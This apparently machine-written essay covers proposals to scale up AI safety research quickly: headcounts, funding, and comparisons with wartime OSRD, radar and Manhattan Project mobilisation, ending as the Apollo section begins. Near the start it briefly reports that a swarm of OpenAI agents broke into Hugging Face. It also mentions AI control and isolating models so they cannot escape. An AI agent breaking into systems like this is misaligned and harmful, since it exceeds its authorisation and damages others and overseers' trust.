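# Expanding AI safety research quickly: past mobilisations, ways of staffing, and the dispute over what safety means

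## AI safety research today and the proposals to expand it quickly

AI safety research is meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Researchers disagree about how broadly to apply the term, but much of the work described as AI safety concerns large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A few frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable of these models. Technical researchers study what happens inside a model (interpretability), test what it can do and tends to do (evaluations), or design safeguards meant to remain effective even if the model works against them (AI control). Others study the laws, standards and institutions that might govern AI, work usually called AI governance.

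Alignment, a narrower term than safety, means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend, including where they cannot check it. A model that helps a user plan a crime is aligned with that user but is still a safety problem. Much of the difficulty is in checking. A developer can read a chatbot's answer and judge it, but has a much harder time judging a system that works alone for days on something few people understand.

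Most organisations that do this work are small. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in two main outside groups to analyse the breach. One of them was Redwood Research, a non-profit with ten technical staff, according to a 2025 headcount.

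Since 2022, several people and organisations have proposed making the field many times larger within a few years. Money does not directly remove two limits on this growth. Absorptive capacity is the amount of money and the number of people a field can take in over a given time and still turn into useful work. Mentor capacity is the number of newcomers that experienced researchers can supervise before the quality of supervision falls. Training a researcher to supervise others takes years, much longer than increasing a budget.

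### How many people work on it

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the AI safety field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs), with about 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. One FTE is one person's full-time work for a year, so two people working half time make one FTE. The paper updates the same author's 2022 estimate of about 300 FTEs in technical work and 100 in non-technical work.

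The author listed organisations and estimated the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and its people's publications, calling the result "an intuitive guess". A reader noticed that Apart Research was listed twice, once with 10 people and once with 40, and the author removed the duplicate. The corrected technical list has 67 active organisations with 604 full-time-equivalent staff. Six of them employ about a third of the staff: the UK government's AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40), the evaluation group METR (31), Google DeepMind (30), Apart Research (30) and the interpretability company Goodfire (29). More than half of the organisations have five people or fewer.

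The count of non-technical staff includes many people whose work few would call research, such as 50 officials at the European AI Office and about 80 people in groups that the author classes as advocacy, including PauseAI. Some of the academic centres on the list also work on ethics and other questions far from catastrophic risk. In these respects, the figure of 1,100 overstates the number of people doing safety research.

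In other respects the count is too low, and this error is probably larger. The count is based on organisations with a recognisable commitment to safety, so it leaves out university researchers who do similar work under another name, many Chinese groups, and company staff who spend only part of their time on safety. Readers of the post were surprised at how few people it lists at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Another reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the current figure is also an undercount, by 50 to 100%. If that is right, there were between 900 and 1,200 technical FTEs in 2025. *Safety Research & Resources*, a secondary compilation, cites a looser estimate from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours of "several thousand people", including researchers at large companies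 and universities.

Paper counts show a similar pattern. Of 954 papers on the safety of frontier AI in 2026, only 150 had a known safety organisation or funder behind them, compared with 5 of 9 in 2019. The totals are rough because a language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, and the boundary with subjects such as fairness is blurred. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that most of the recent growth has come from people whom a list of dedicated organisations would miss. How many people should be counted depends on how safety is defined.

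The growth rates are calculated from the headcounts. If a group grows from *a* to *b* people in three years, its yearly growth factor is the cube root of *b*/*a*, and the number of years it needs to grow tenfold is ln 10 divided by the natural logarithm of that factor.

| Staff | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year | Years to grow tenfold at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% | 10 |
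| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% | 4.3 |
| All | 400 | 1,100 | 40% | 6.8 |

The first row is the most reliable, but even its figures for 2022 and 2025 are not directly comparable, because the later list covers more organisations. Part of the apparent doubling comes from a better search. This problem is worse in the second row. About half of the non-technical staff counted in 2025 belonged to organisations founded before 2022, and a fair number of them may have already been there in 2022 but not counted.

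The author also fitted a curve to the technical data from 2010 to 2025 and got growth of 21% a year, which would put a tenfold rise twelve years away. This figure understates past growth because the curve counts each organisation's 2025 staff from the day it was founded, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers as early as 2010. The data support only a rough estimate of 21 to 26% a year. One reader estimated that the number of people working to make AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40% a year. On those figures, safety researchers were a shrinking share of the people working on AI.

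Increasing the number of technical researchers tenfold in two years would require the field to grow by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten) each year, from 600 people to 1,900 after one year and 6,000 after two. Leaving departures aside, growth of 26% a year adds roughly one newcomer for every four existing researchers. The faster rate would add more than two for every existing researcher, and at the start of the second year most of the existing researchers would have been in post for less than twelve months. Mentor capacity therefore matters, since the people who would supervise the newcomers are the ones in shortest supply.

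### The money: spent, pledged and projected

Published figures for AI safety funding often mix what donors have spent, what they have promised and what others expect them to give. These amounts differ by a factor of about a hundred.

The largest funder so far is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which distributes mainly the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) puts its total for 2025 at over $1bn, up more than 50% in a year, and Smith says it is on track for $2bn in 2026. Both totals cover all of its causes, including global health and farm animal welfare. Its published grants for AI safety in 2025 come to roughly $400m, counting two funds, one of which also covers other catastrophic risks. The Chronicle of Philanthropy puts its total spending on building the field at more than $580m,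 including $30m given in 2017 to OpenAI, then a little-known non-profit laboratory. That total probably leaves out many of the 2025 grants. Single grants have become large relative to the groups that get them. For example, Redwood Research received $36m in November 2025.

Coefficient has also begun to draw on other donors. Tuna told Stanford PACS, Stanford University's centre on philanthropy, that over $200m of the 2025 total came from people other than herself and her husband.

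Fortune (2025) describes the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture and critic of the field, who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. She traces much of their funding to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible using evidence and reasoning. She names Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted over the collapse of his exchange FTX, and puts their combined funding at more than $1bn. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, cited her research as evidence that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Her total covers all efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or something comparable), including campaigning, so it does not measure spending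 on research. It also covers several donors, so it does not contradict the Chronicle's lower figure for one funder.

The pledges are far larger and far less specific. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) put the stake held by the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit left with a large share of OpenAI after the company's 2025 reorganisation, at 26%, worth about $220bn in May 2026. But the foundation plans to give away about $1bn in 2026 across all its causes, which include the life sciences, the economic effects of AI and support for communities. It puts safety research under "AI resilience", along with biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

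Anthropic's seven founders have promised 80% of their shares to charity. At the offer price when the company went public in November 2026, the promised shares were worth $112bn, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that its 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232bn, though many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Nobody knows yet how much of this money will go to AI safety. Charities working on extreme poverty and animal welfare also hope to receive some of it.

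The best-known projection comes from Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive. He told Smith that new wealth from AI could add "$40-ish billion dollars a year" to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. He based this on a model by Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. She estimated that public listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370bn in new charitable assets, which would provide $37bn a year if donors spent 10% of their assets annually. *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* gives a range of $37bn to $100bn, calls the exercise speculative and doubts whether donors will honour pledges they made before a listing. The Next Web stressed that Berger's figure depended on both companies going public, which Anthropic has since done.

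The $40bn covers all causes, and Berger did not say how much of it AI safety might receive. Even a small share would be large for this field. If 5% went to safety, a share chosen here only to show scale, that would be $2bn a year, or five times Coefficient's published safety grants for 2025.

The projection also depends on share prices. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen to the field if the frontier companies lost 80% of their value within two years. Employees' shares and the OpenAI Foundation's stake would fall together, and Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn also have much of their wealth in AI. One commenter cited a 10% estimate of the chance of such a crash, generated by Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. The field could therefore hire thousands of people in a good year and be unable to pay them two years later.

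Some of the people who would handle the money doubt that the field can use it quickly. Kumar Garg, whose organisation Renaissance Philanthropy matches donors with scientific projects, told KSL that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". In *The Flood*, Leicht argues this in detail about safety policy in Washington, where he counts only a handful of advocacy organisations, most with similar tactics. He argues that new donors would either push far too much money through those few, inviting a political backlash, or hold back altogether. He wants a wider range of organisations in place before the money comes. He is writing about political spending, and laboratories differ from lobby groups, but the problem he describes is a field's limited capacity to absorb money.

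### The proposals

The simplest proposals to expand AI safety research quickly go back at least to 2022, when people in the field discussed an AI safety institute with hundreds to thousands of researchers. At the upper end, it would have been several times larger than the entire field as counted that year.

Samuel Hammond, an economist, gave the idea a more definite shape in May 2023. He argued in Politico for a new Manhattan Project, after the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and set out the details in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). The project would have five functions:

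1. It would bring together the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety protocols and hold back the race between them.
2. It would use their expertise to speed up the construction of government-owned data centres under the highest security, cut off from outside networks so that a powerful model could not escape.
3. It would compel the companies to collaborate on safety and alignment research, and to train and test risky models in secure facilities.
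4. It would give academics and other outside scientists the means to study the insides of large models.
5. It would run a cloud platform on which the government could train models for its own use.

Hammond proposed sorting research into tiers by risk, much as laboratories that handle pathogens are. Low-risk work would continue as before. Companies building models somewhat beyond GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, would have to disclose their plans and accept outside audits. The largest training runs could take place only in government data centres. Officials from the Department of Energy or another civilian agency would oversee the project, and existing safety groups would have a large say in its research priorities or might even run it.

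He gives no target for staff, but he expects many of the new data centres to serve as "a jobs program" for interpretability, which he describes as labour-intensive work limited by a lack of access to large models. He compares the original Manhattan Project's cost of $24bn in today's money with an upper estimate of $200m for training GPT-4, and thinks several billion dollars would let the government train models at the limit of what was then possible.

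This last part of the plan makes it hard to classify, because it combines research into preventing harm, such as tests, safeguards and an understanding of how models work, with a state effort to build more capable AI, which is normally judged by what the resulting system can do. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund an effort to build such AI. The programme would be modelled on the Manhattan Project and would race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at every kind of mental task. Hammond's essay uses the same historical comparison for a different purpose, but he too wants the government to build models "far more powerful than what is currently economical by private actors", including dangerous ones. He argues that researchers can learn how such models fail only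 by having them to study, ideally years before companies can afford to sell them. He openly contrasts his programme with proposals to pause.

The 2026 proposals are more modest and closer to hiring people. Several came in September, after the heads of the leading companies had publicly agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the advance of the most capable systems. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* lists some of them. Coefficient Giving opened Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new safety organisations, which offers up to $2m to develop an idea, up to $20m to build an organisation at scale, and more in exceptional cases. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, announced a Mathematical AI Safety Institute in the San Francisco Bay Area. It aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and to have 30 to 100 by September 2027. With 100, it would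 be twice the size of the largest technical group in the 2025 count, and most of them would be new to the subject. Resolution, an organisation that aims to use AI systems as research staff, has received a $160m grant.

Other appeals address individuals. 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026) includes an article by Luisa Rodriguez, dated 30 November, under the line "Spend 2027 working on AI safety". A few days earlier, Rob Wiblin wrote there about seven projects that he thinks millions of people could help with.

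The government's role is still small. In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would give $100m a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates advanced models. The centre had ten people in the 2025 headcount. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the draft would also require frontier companies to undergo regular audits by independent organisations licensed by the centre. Those auditors would need trained staff too, and would presumably recruit from the same few hundred technical researchers. Transformer thought the bill was unlikely to pass because House Democrats had signalled strong opposition and the Republican leadership was reportedly sceptical.

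## Wartime research in the United States: the OSRD, the Radiation Laboratory and the Manhattan Project

People who propose a rapid expansion of AI safety research often model it on the Manhattan Project, as Hammond did. The project was part of a much larger mobilisation of American scientists between 1939 and 1945. Most of that mobilisation went through the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), a civilian agency that paid universities and companies to work on military problems. OSRD ran the early research on the atomic bomb and handed the project to the Army in 1943, when most of the remaining work was engineering and construction. It also funded the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which developed radar.

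### The slow start

In August 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt about the possibility of a uranium bomb, and Albert Einstein signed it. Roosevelt received it in October and set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, describes the committee's first years as "not-terribly-productive".

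In 1941 Briggs delayed the work. British physicists had calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium, not the tons that earlier estimates suggested, and they sent him their findings. *Industrializing a small field* (2026), an essay on the period's lessons for AI safety, cites Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* as saying that Briggs put the reports in his safe and did not show them to his committee. They had no effect until Mark Oliphant, a physicist working in Britain, flew to the United States and pressed the findings on American scientists.

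By then Briggs's committee belonged to a larger organisation. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research institution, feared that the United States would enter the war with outdated weapons. On 12 June 1940 he took Roosevelt a one-page proposal for a National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), and Roosevelt approved it. Bush brought in four senior colleagues: Karl Compton, the president of MIT; James Conant, the president of Harvard; Frank Jewett, who led both the National Academy of Sciences and Bell Labs; and Richard Tolman, a dean at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). The commissioner of patents and one representative each from the Army and the Navy brought the membership to eight. The members filled the posts below them largely with people they knew.

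The NDRC took over Briggs's committee but did not immediately speed up its work. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reports that the NDRC's leaders disagreed about whether fission had any military relevance and asked physicists not deeply involved in the subject to review it. The reviewers recommended a "strongly intensified effort", and spending tripled, though only to a few hundred thousand dollars. The decision to go further came in October 1941, when Bush told Roosevelt what the British and American results suggested and how uncertain they still were. On 16 December, nine days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt urged Bush to press ahead as fast as possible.

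More than two years had passed since Einstein's letter reached the President. Bush had been able to go to Roosevelt directly for 16 months before the October meeting, so access alone cannot explain the change of pace. His access became decisive once he had stronger evidence to bring.

### Research by contract

At its first meeting, on 2 July 1940, the NDRC decided to pay outside institutions for research instead of hiring scientists to do it. Until then, the federal government had funded very little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture. In June 1941 Roosevelt put the NDRC under the new OSRD, with Bush as director. According to the National Archives' Prologue Magazine, OSRD could contract with individuals, companies and scientific organisations, and it also handled development and medical research. OSRD left existing programmes alone (Baxter, 1968, *Scientists Against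 Time*). The government's aeronautics committee, for example, continued its own work on aircraft.

OSRD went looking for most of its contractors. In the summer of 1940 the NDRC surveyed universities about their facilities, staff and current research, and compiled a directory that people in the agency called "the Bible". According to Gross and Sampat, a weapons contract then usually came about in four steps:

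1. A section of specialists, often working with officers who knew the problem in the field, wrote a plan that named possible contractors and estimated the cost and duration.
2. The committee voted on these plans every week and passed them to Bush, who made the final decision. He could approve urgent requests on the spot.
3. OSRD sent the contractor a letter of intent. Work almost always started then, weeks or months before anyone signed the contract.
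4. The contractor studied the problem by whatever methods it thought best and delivered a final report by an agreed date. Contracts ran for short periods, such as six months, and OSRD extended them if the work was going well.

This description relies heavily on Irvin Stewart, who wrote OSRD's official history. Gross and Sampat warn that the people who recorded the agency's story had policy aims. OSRD's budget figures are harder to slant and show the same speed, rising from $6.2m in 1940–41 to $39.6m in 1941–42 and $142.5m in 1942–43. By the middle of 1946 OSRD had spent about $536m on research and development through more than 2,500 contracts. Its staff peaked at 1,500, of whom 850 were full-time paid employees, while tens of thousands of scientists worked on its contracts.

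Contracting also made supervision easier. OSRD could pay for groups that already had leaders, equipment and colleagues who knew one another's abilities, whereas an agency that hired thousands of scientists would have needed to find people to lead them. Gross and Sampat (2020) add in *Organizing Crisis Innovation*, an earlier version of their study, that OSRD placed much of the work in university facilities to avoid disrupting universities by moving their staff. AI safety funders could likewise approach existing computer science groups, although most of the groups' leaders would be new to the subject.

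Companies needed more persuading than universities. Under the NDRC's first contract terms, the government alone would decide who owned any invention, and several firms refused to sign. A firm's best engineers might develop something close to its ordinary business, and the government could then license it to a competitor. After long negotiations, the NDRC gave companies the first right to patent their inventions and kept a free licence for military use. It still applied the stricter terms where public money had paid for most of the equipment and training, as in the large university laboratories.

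The OSRD put speed and quality ahead of spreading money evenly. It preferred institutions that could start with the fewest new staff and buildings. MIT received 23% of OSRD research spending and Caltech 17%, and the ten largest university contractors together received over 60%. Bush and his colleagues expected criticism for this and accepted it.

OSRD's medical branch, by contrast, took proposals from laboratories. More than thirty committees of medical researchers graded them, and the branch usually funded what the committees recommended. When an important problem attracted no proposals, the branch's members approached suitable researchers themselves. So OSRD used both active recruitment, in which the organiser picks the people it needs and persuades them to change subject, and something close to an open call, in which it chooses among applicants.

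### The Radiation Laboratory

Radar finds distant ships and aircraft by sending out radio waves and detecting the echoes. Physicists understood the principle well before the war, but existing equipment could not produce strong enough waves at the very short wavelengths that the military needed. In the autumn of 1940 a British mission under Sir Henry Tizard brought the United States a device that could produce them, the cavity magnetron. The NDRC decided to set up a laboratory to develop radar that used it and chose MIT, which had a few scientists with microwave experience, could attract more, and was close to the sea and Boston's airport for tests.

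Work at the Radiation Laboratory began on 10 November 1940, several months before MIT and the NDRC settled the contract. The director, Lee DuBridge, was a physicist from the University of Rochester. He started with about 20 scientists and recruited physicists and electrical engineers, including professors, students and recent graduates, from universities and companies. Ernest Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist who had invented the cyclotron, helped to find them. Many early recruits were nuclear physicists with no background in radar.

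At its peak the laboratory had nearly 4,000 people. Even if it reached that size only at the end of the war, in August 1945, its staff must have roughly tripled each year on average. Increasing the number of technical AI safety researchers tenfold in two years would require a similar rate, a factor of 3.2 a year. The comparison somewhat favours the laboratory, because its total includes technicians and support staff, while the count of safety researchers mostly does not. The laboratory's growth still shows that a research organisation can expand at about this rate, with mostly inexperienced people, and produce useful work.

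The Radiation Laboratory produced results early. By January 1941 its staff were testing radar sets from the roofs of MIT buildings, and in February the Army asked for experimental sets for its planes. By 1943 the core technology had advanced far enough for much of the work to move to engineering, production and deployment. The laboratory eventually supported research and development on more than 100 radar systems, and the American military bought over $3bn worth of radar during the war.

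The growth was probably easier to absorb because a newcomer could test a radar set and soon learn whether it detected an aircraft, without waiting for a senior colleague's opinion. It probably also helped that the military kept asking for new versions of a device that already worked, for use on land, at sea and in the air, which gave each new group plenty of well-defined work.

Some people thought that the Radiation Laboratory had become too large to run efficiently and wanted to spread its work over several universities. The NDRC refused, because the parts of a radar system depend on one another and dividing the laboratory would have made coordination and security harder. It did move the work on jamming enemy radar, which had different aims and needed tighter secrecy, to a separate laboratory at Harvard. Frederick Terman of Stanford led that laboratory, which grew to about 800 people.

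Few companies had the equipment or experience to make radar, so researchers could not simply hand a working model to a manufacturer, as the organisers had expected. Manufacturers sent engineers to MIT to learn about each device, and in the later years these engineers often followed a project from start to finish. The laboratory also sent scientists to military bases and to the front to help install the sets and train operators.

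### The Manhattan Project

An atomic bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 is a rare form of uranium that is very hard to separate from the common form. Plutonium hardly exists in nature and has to be made in a nuclear reactor. In May 1942 OSRD had five methods under study and no clear favourite. Three would separate uranium-235 by passing a gas through fine barriers, spinning it in centrifuges or bending a beam of charged atoms with magnets. The other two would make plutonium in reactors that used either graphite or heavy water to slow neutrons.

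The heads of the research groups proposed starting pilot plants for all five methods before any had been shown to work. They expected to waste money on the methods that failed, but they feared that Germany was also working on a bomb and thought that even a short delay might be disastrous. It was far from clear which methods would succeed. In December 1942 the Chicago group produced the first controlled chain reaction in a graphite pile, but that pile would have taken 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. By the spring of 1943 OSRD had abandoned the centrifuge, and it dropped heavy water soon afterwards.

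On 1 May 1943 OSRD transferred its fission research contracts to the Manhattan Project, which the Army Corps of Engineers ran under General Leslie Groves. By then OSRD had placed about 100 of these contracts, worth $19m, or around 1% of the bomb's final cost.

The rest of the money mostly went on factories. In December 1942 Bush estimated that the project would cost $400m, but Wellerstein puts the final figure at about $2bn. According to the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, monthly spending rose from $2m in January 1943 to $69m in January 1944 and peaked at $111m in August 1944. The project had spent $1.9bn by the end of 1945; the often-quoted total of $2.2bn includes 1946. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* compares the organisation in many ways to a large construction company, buying land, letting contracts and building houses for its workers.

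*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts the project's peak employment at 125,310, in June 1944. About 22 months earlier, the project had existed mostly on paper. Most of the employees worked at the two large production sites, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State. Only a very small share worked at Los Alamos in New Mexico, where scientists designed the bomb.

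| Part of the project | Share of spending | People at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge and Hanford: building and running the plants | about 80% | the great majority |
| Los Alamos: research and bomb design | 4% | about 2,000 at most, or under 2% |
| Everything else, including research at universities | about 16% | the remainder |

Construction employment peaked in early 1944, and plant operation then became the largest task. Research continued in Chicago, Berkeley and New York as well as at Los Alamos, but everything outside Oak Ridge and Hanford, including work that wasn't research, took only a fifth of the money. The total of 125,000 people doesn't show that research can expand quickly, because most of them were builders and plant operators. Los Alamos and the Radiation Laboratory, with a few thousand people each, are closer in size to the AI safety programmes now under discussion.

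In an average month, about 20% of construction workers at Hanford and 17% at Oak Ridge left, compared with 6.6% of the workers who ran the Oak Ridge plants. To maintain its workforce, the Manhattan Project had to make about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. A building site can survive this turnover because a new carpenter is useful within days, but a research group that lost a fifth of its members every month could hardly do research.

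The Manhattan Project recruited each kind of worker differently. According to the Manhattan District's own history of its staffing, unions supplied skilled craftsmen, while paid recruiters toured the country for labourers and plant operators. The project obtained scientists through contracts with universities and companies or persuaded employers to release them. It also searched the Army for soldiers with technical training and had picked out more than 3,600 by August 1945. University researchers probably received the project's largest pay rises. Officials thought many of their demands excessive but paid because the work could not succeed without these researchers.

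The simplest bomb design at Los Alamos was a gun that fired one piece of bomb material into another, forming a mass large enough to explode. In the spring of 1944, measurements showed that plutonium from a reactor gives off too many stray neutrons for this method. The reaction would begin before the two pieces had fully met, and the bomb would fizzle. The gun still suited uranium-235, but Los Alamos had to find another design to use Hanford's plutonium.

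The alternative was implosion, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it from every side at once. A small group had worked on it since 1943 without much priority. The laboratory gave up the plutonium gun in July 1944, and in August its director, Robert Oppenheimer, reorganised the staff around implosion, with one division under the physicist Robert Bacher for the bomb's core and another under the Harvard chemist George Kistiakowsky for the explosives. The laboratory tested the design at Alamogordo, New Mexico, on 16 July 1945, less than a year after the reorganisation.

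The laboratory could change direction this quickly because the measurements were hard to dispute and Oppenheimer had the authority to reassign people. It also helped that the small group had kept working on implosion while it was unpopular. If the programme had put everyone on the leading design, it would have had to start implosion research from nothing.

### How far the comparison with AI safety holds

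The wartime projects started with much of the science settled. Radar depended on well-known physics and a British device that already worked. The bomb was less certain, but by late 1941 physicists could calculate roughly how much material it would need. Conant wrote after the war that there had been no time for basic research, so "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account".

OSRD's work on penicillin shows how much this mattered. Mould already produced the drug, and the difficulty was making enough of it. American output rose from 425 million units a month in December 1943 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945. At the same time, OSRD backed chemists trying to synthesise penicillin before its molecular structure was known. Some promised results within months. The programme closed without success when natural production made it unnecessary. Both efforts had urgent demand and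 capable people.

AI safety research has problems of both types. Laboratories already know how to test models for dangerous abilities and monitor AI agents, and more staff could extend that work to more models and risks. Nobody yet knows how to confirm the aims of a system whose work people cannot check. A large budget and a deadline may produce useful knowledge about that problem without solving it, as they did with synthetic penicillin.

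Success was also much easier to recognise during the war. A radar set found the submarine or missed it, and the Alamogordo test settled whether implosion worked. Safety researchers can show that a safeguard fails by breaking it, but if nobody has broken it, that may be because no capable enough attacker has tried. Safety research results also have to reach the people who build AI systems. OSRD had officers on its committees and scientists at the front, and the armed forces, its main customer, wanted what it made. A safety group outside the frontier companies has no such customer unless a company or a regulator decides to adopt its methods.

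The gap in authority is wider still. Bush answered to the President. The Manhattan Project held the highest priority in the national labour system, so the government's employment service sent it applicants before other employers. When the project ran short of machinists, the War Manpower Commission forced other firms to release theirs, despite protests from employers with urgent war work of their own. The project could also ask draft boards to let young scientists stay in their laboratories. AI safety funders have none of these powers. They can offer money, but the frontier companies can usually offer more.

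That authority received little outside scrutiny. According to Wellerstein, Bush kept the project's early funding from Congress to protect its secrecy, and officials turned away members who asked questions. The cost rose fivefold with little challenge. The project began as a way to deter a German bomb, but by the end officials generally assumed that the United States would use the weapon, against Japan. A group of scientists at the University of Chicago tried to open a discussion of this change, but those in power did not take their proposals seriously. Wellerstein concludes that only a threat comparable to the fear of a Nazi bomb could justify repeating the arrangement.

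By October 1941, according to Stewart's history, OSRD research had involved 78% of the country's leading physicists and 52% of its leading chemists. Few of the physicists who came to MIT in 1940 were radar specialists; they were good at physics in general and learned radar on the job. AI safety has only about 600 technical researchers, but the group comparable to those physicists is the much larger number of people in machine learning, computer security, mathematics and related subjects. Many of them could probably learn safety research as quickly as the physicists learned radar.

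Persuading researchers to move into AI safety is harder than persuading scientists to join war research was in 1940. Many scientists had friends or relatives in the armed forces, and Conant believed that people surpassed themselves when those close to them faced battle. Most researchers who could move into AI safety today have other well-paid work they consider worthwhile, and many do not think the danger is urgent.

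### The race with Germany

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, draws a warning from the same history. Szilard and other physicists supported the bomb because they thought Germany was ahead, and Belfield argues that they were wrong. The German leadership decided against a large atomic programme in June 1942 because it expected the work to take too long to affect the war and needed the materials and labour elsewhere. So the United States ended up racing an opponent with no serious programme. Belfield thinks the main effect was to bring nuclear weapons into the world sooner, perhaps by a decade.

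Belfield finds the same mistake in the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American analysts believed the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. A secret estimate in 1961 put the number at four. He fears that people who care about AI safety will one day support a rush to build advanced AI because they believe a less careful rival is about to build it first. He wants firm evidence of such a rival before anyone starts, and suggests looking for it in the movement of leading researchers and the use of large computers. He also warns that secrecy can protect a false belief by keeping contrary evidence from the people who need it.

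The dates weaken the charge that the scientists made a mistake. Roosevelt approved the expanded programme in October 1941, eight months before the German decision, when nobody in Washington could have known what Germany would decide. According to the US Department of Energy's history of the project (2010), Allied fears lasted until 1944, when the ALSOS intelligence mission investigated the German work. Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to act on what they knew. The estimate of a decade is also speculative. British scientists had reached the key result themselves, and Soviet scientists might have built a bomb without stolen American plans, though more slowly.

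Belfield's argument is stronger for the period after 1942. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, resigned in late 1944 when he learned there was no German bomb to deter. Belfield describes him as the only scientist who did so. One reader pointed out that the others had the same information and stayed. Once a programme has plants, careers and a sense of mission behind it, stopping it is much harder than not starting it would have been.

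How far this applies to AI depends on what a programme produces. A country that spends heavily on tests and safeguards because it overestimates a rival wastes some money but ends up with better tests and safeguards, whereas one that builds the most capable AI for the same reason may create the danger it feared. Belfield's warning therefore applies most to plans that combine safety work with building more capable AI, such as Hammond's, and to the proposal for a state race to artificial general intelligence that the US-China commission put to Congress. It applies to a pure safety programme only to the extent that the research also makes AI systems more powerful, an effect known as capability spillover.

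### Recruiting senior people

*Industrializing a small field*, published in August 2026, draws a more hopeful lesson from the period. It credits the mobilisation above all to Bush, who won authority and money from Roosevelt and then personally recruited a handful of senior academics to bring in the rest. The essay argues that AI safety funders mostly wait for people to apply, and that they should instead decide what research they need, find established scientists working on something close to it, and ask what it would take for them to switch. The aim is to move whole computer science groups at once instead of adding individual trainees to small programmes.

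The essay gives one example from research on verifying that AI developers keep to an agreement. Some of this research uses an idea from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell about opponents who will cheat only if they are unlikely to be caught. The essay reports no public sign that any safety funder had offered the two of them money to continue. Funders may have approached them privately, and a single case is weak evidence of general practice. Still, an invitation would cost almost nothing, and a senior researcher who accepted could bring in students and colleagues and supervise them, which would ease the field's shortage of mentors.

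OSRD's record supports the essay's main point. The NDRC sought out the institutions it wanted, and several of the largest programmes began that way. But the essay's account of Bush omits that Briggs locked away the British reports in 1941, when his committee had been part of Bush's organisation for about a year. A circle of eminent people with access to the President did not prevent that failure, and it took a visitor with no position in the American programme to get the reports read.

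The medical branch worked mainly from proposals and still contributed to large advances in treating infection and malaria. Because the medical and weapons branches worked on such different problems, their results cannot show which method of recruitment was better. Active recruitment makes most sense when the organisers already know what they need. Bush's committee usually did, because officers could describe the submarine or aircraft they wanted to detect. Proposals from researchers are more useful when the organisers may have overlooked the best idea.

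Recruiting through personal contacts also gives great influence to the few people who choose. Bush's circle included the presidents of MIT and Harvard, which were the largest and third-largest university contractors. During a war, with an agreed enemy, this was tolerable because it saved time. An AI safety funder who relied only on acquaintances would tend to spread the existing field's views, including any shared mistakes.

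A survey like the one the NDRC ran in 1940 would be a partial remedy and would not require presidential authority. Before placing most of its contracts, the committee asked universities across the country what their people could do. An AI safety funder could compile a similar directory of research groups in neighbouring subjects within a few months, then approach people nobody in the field had met.

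## The Apollo programme

The Apollo programme put American astronauts on the Moon. *Managing the Moon Program* dates it from 25 May 1961, when President John F. Kennedy announced the goal, to the sixth and last landing in December 1972. Kennedy spoke six weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. He wanted the first landing before the decade ended, and it took place on 20 July 1969. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), a civilian agency then less than three years old, ran the programme. Like OSRD, NASA paid other organisations to do most of the work, but it did so in peacetime and over a longer period.

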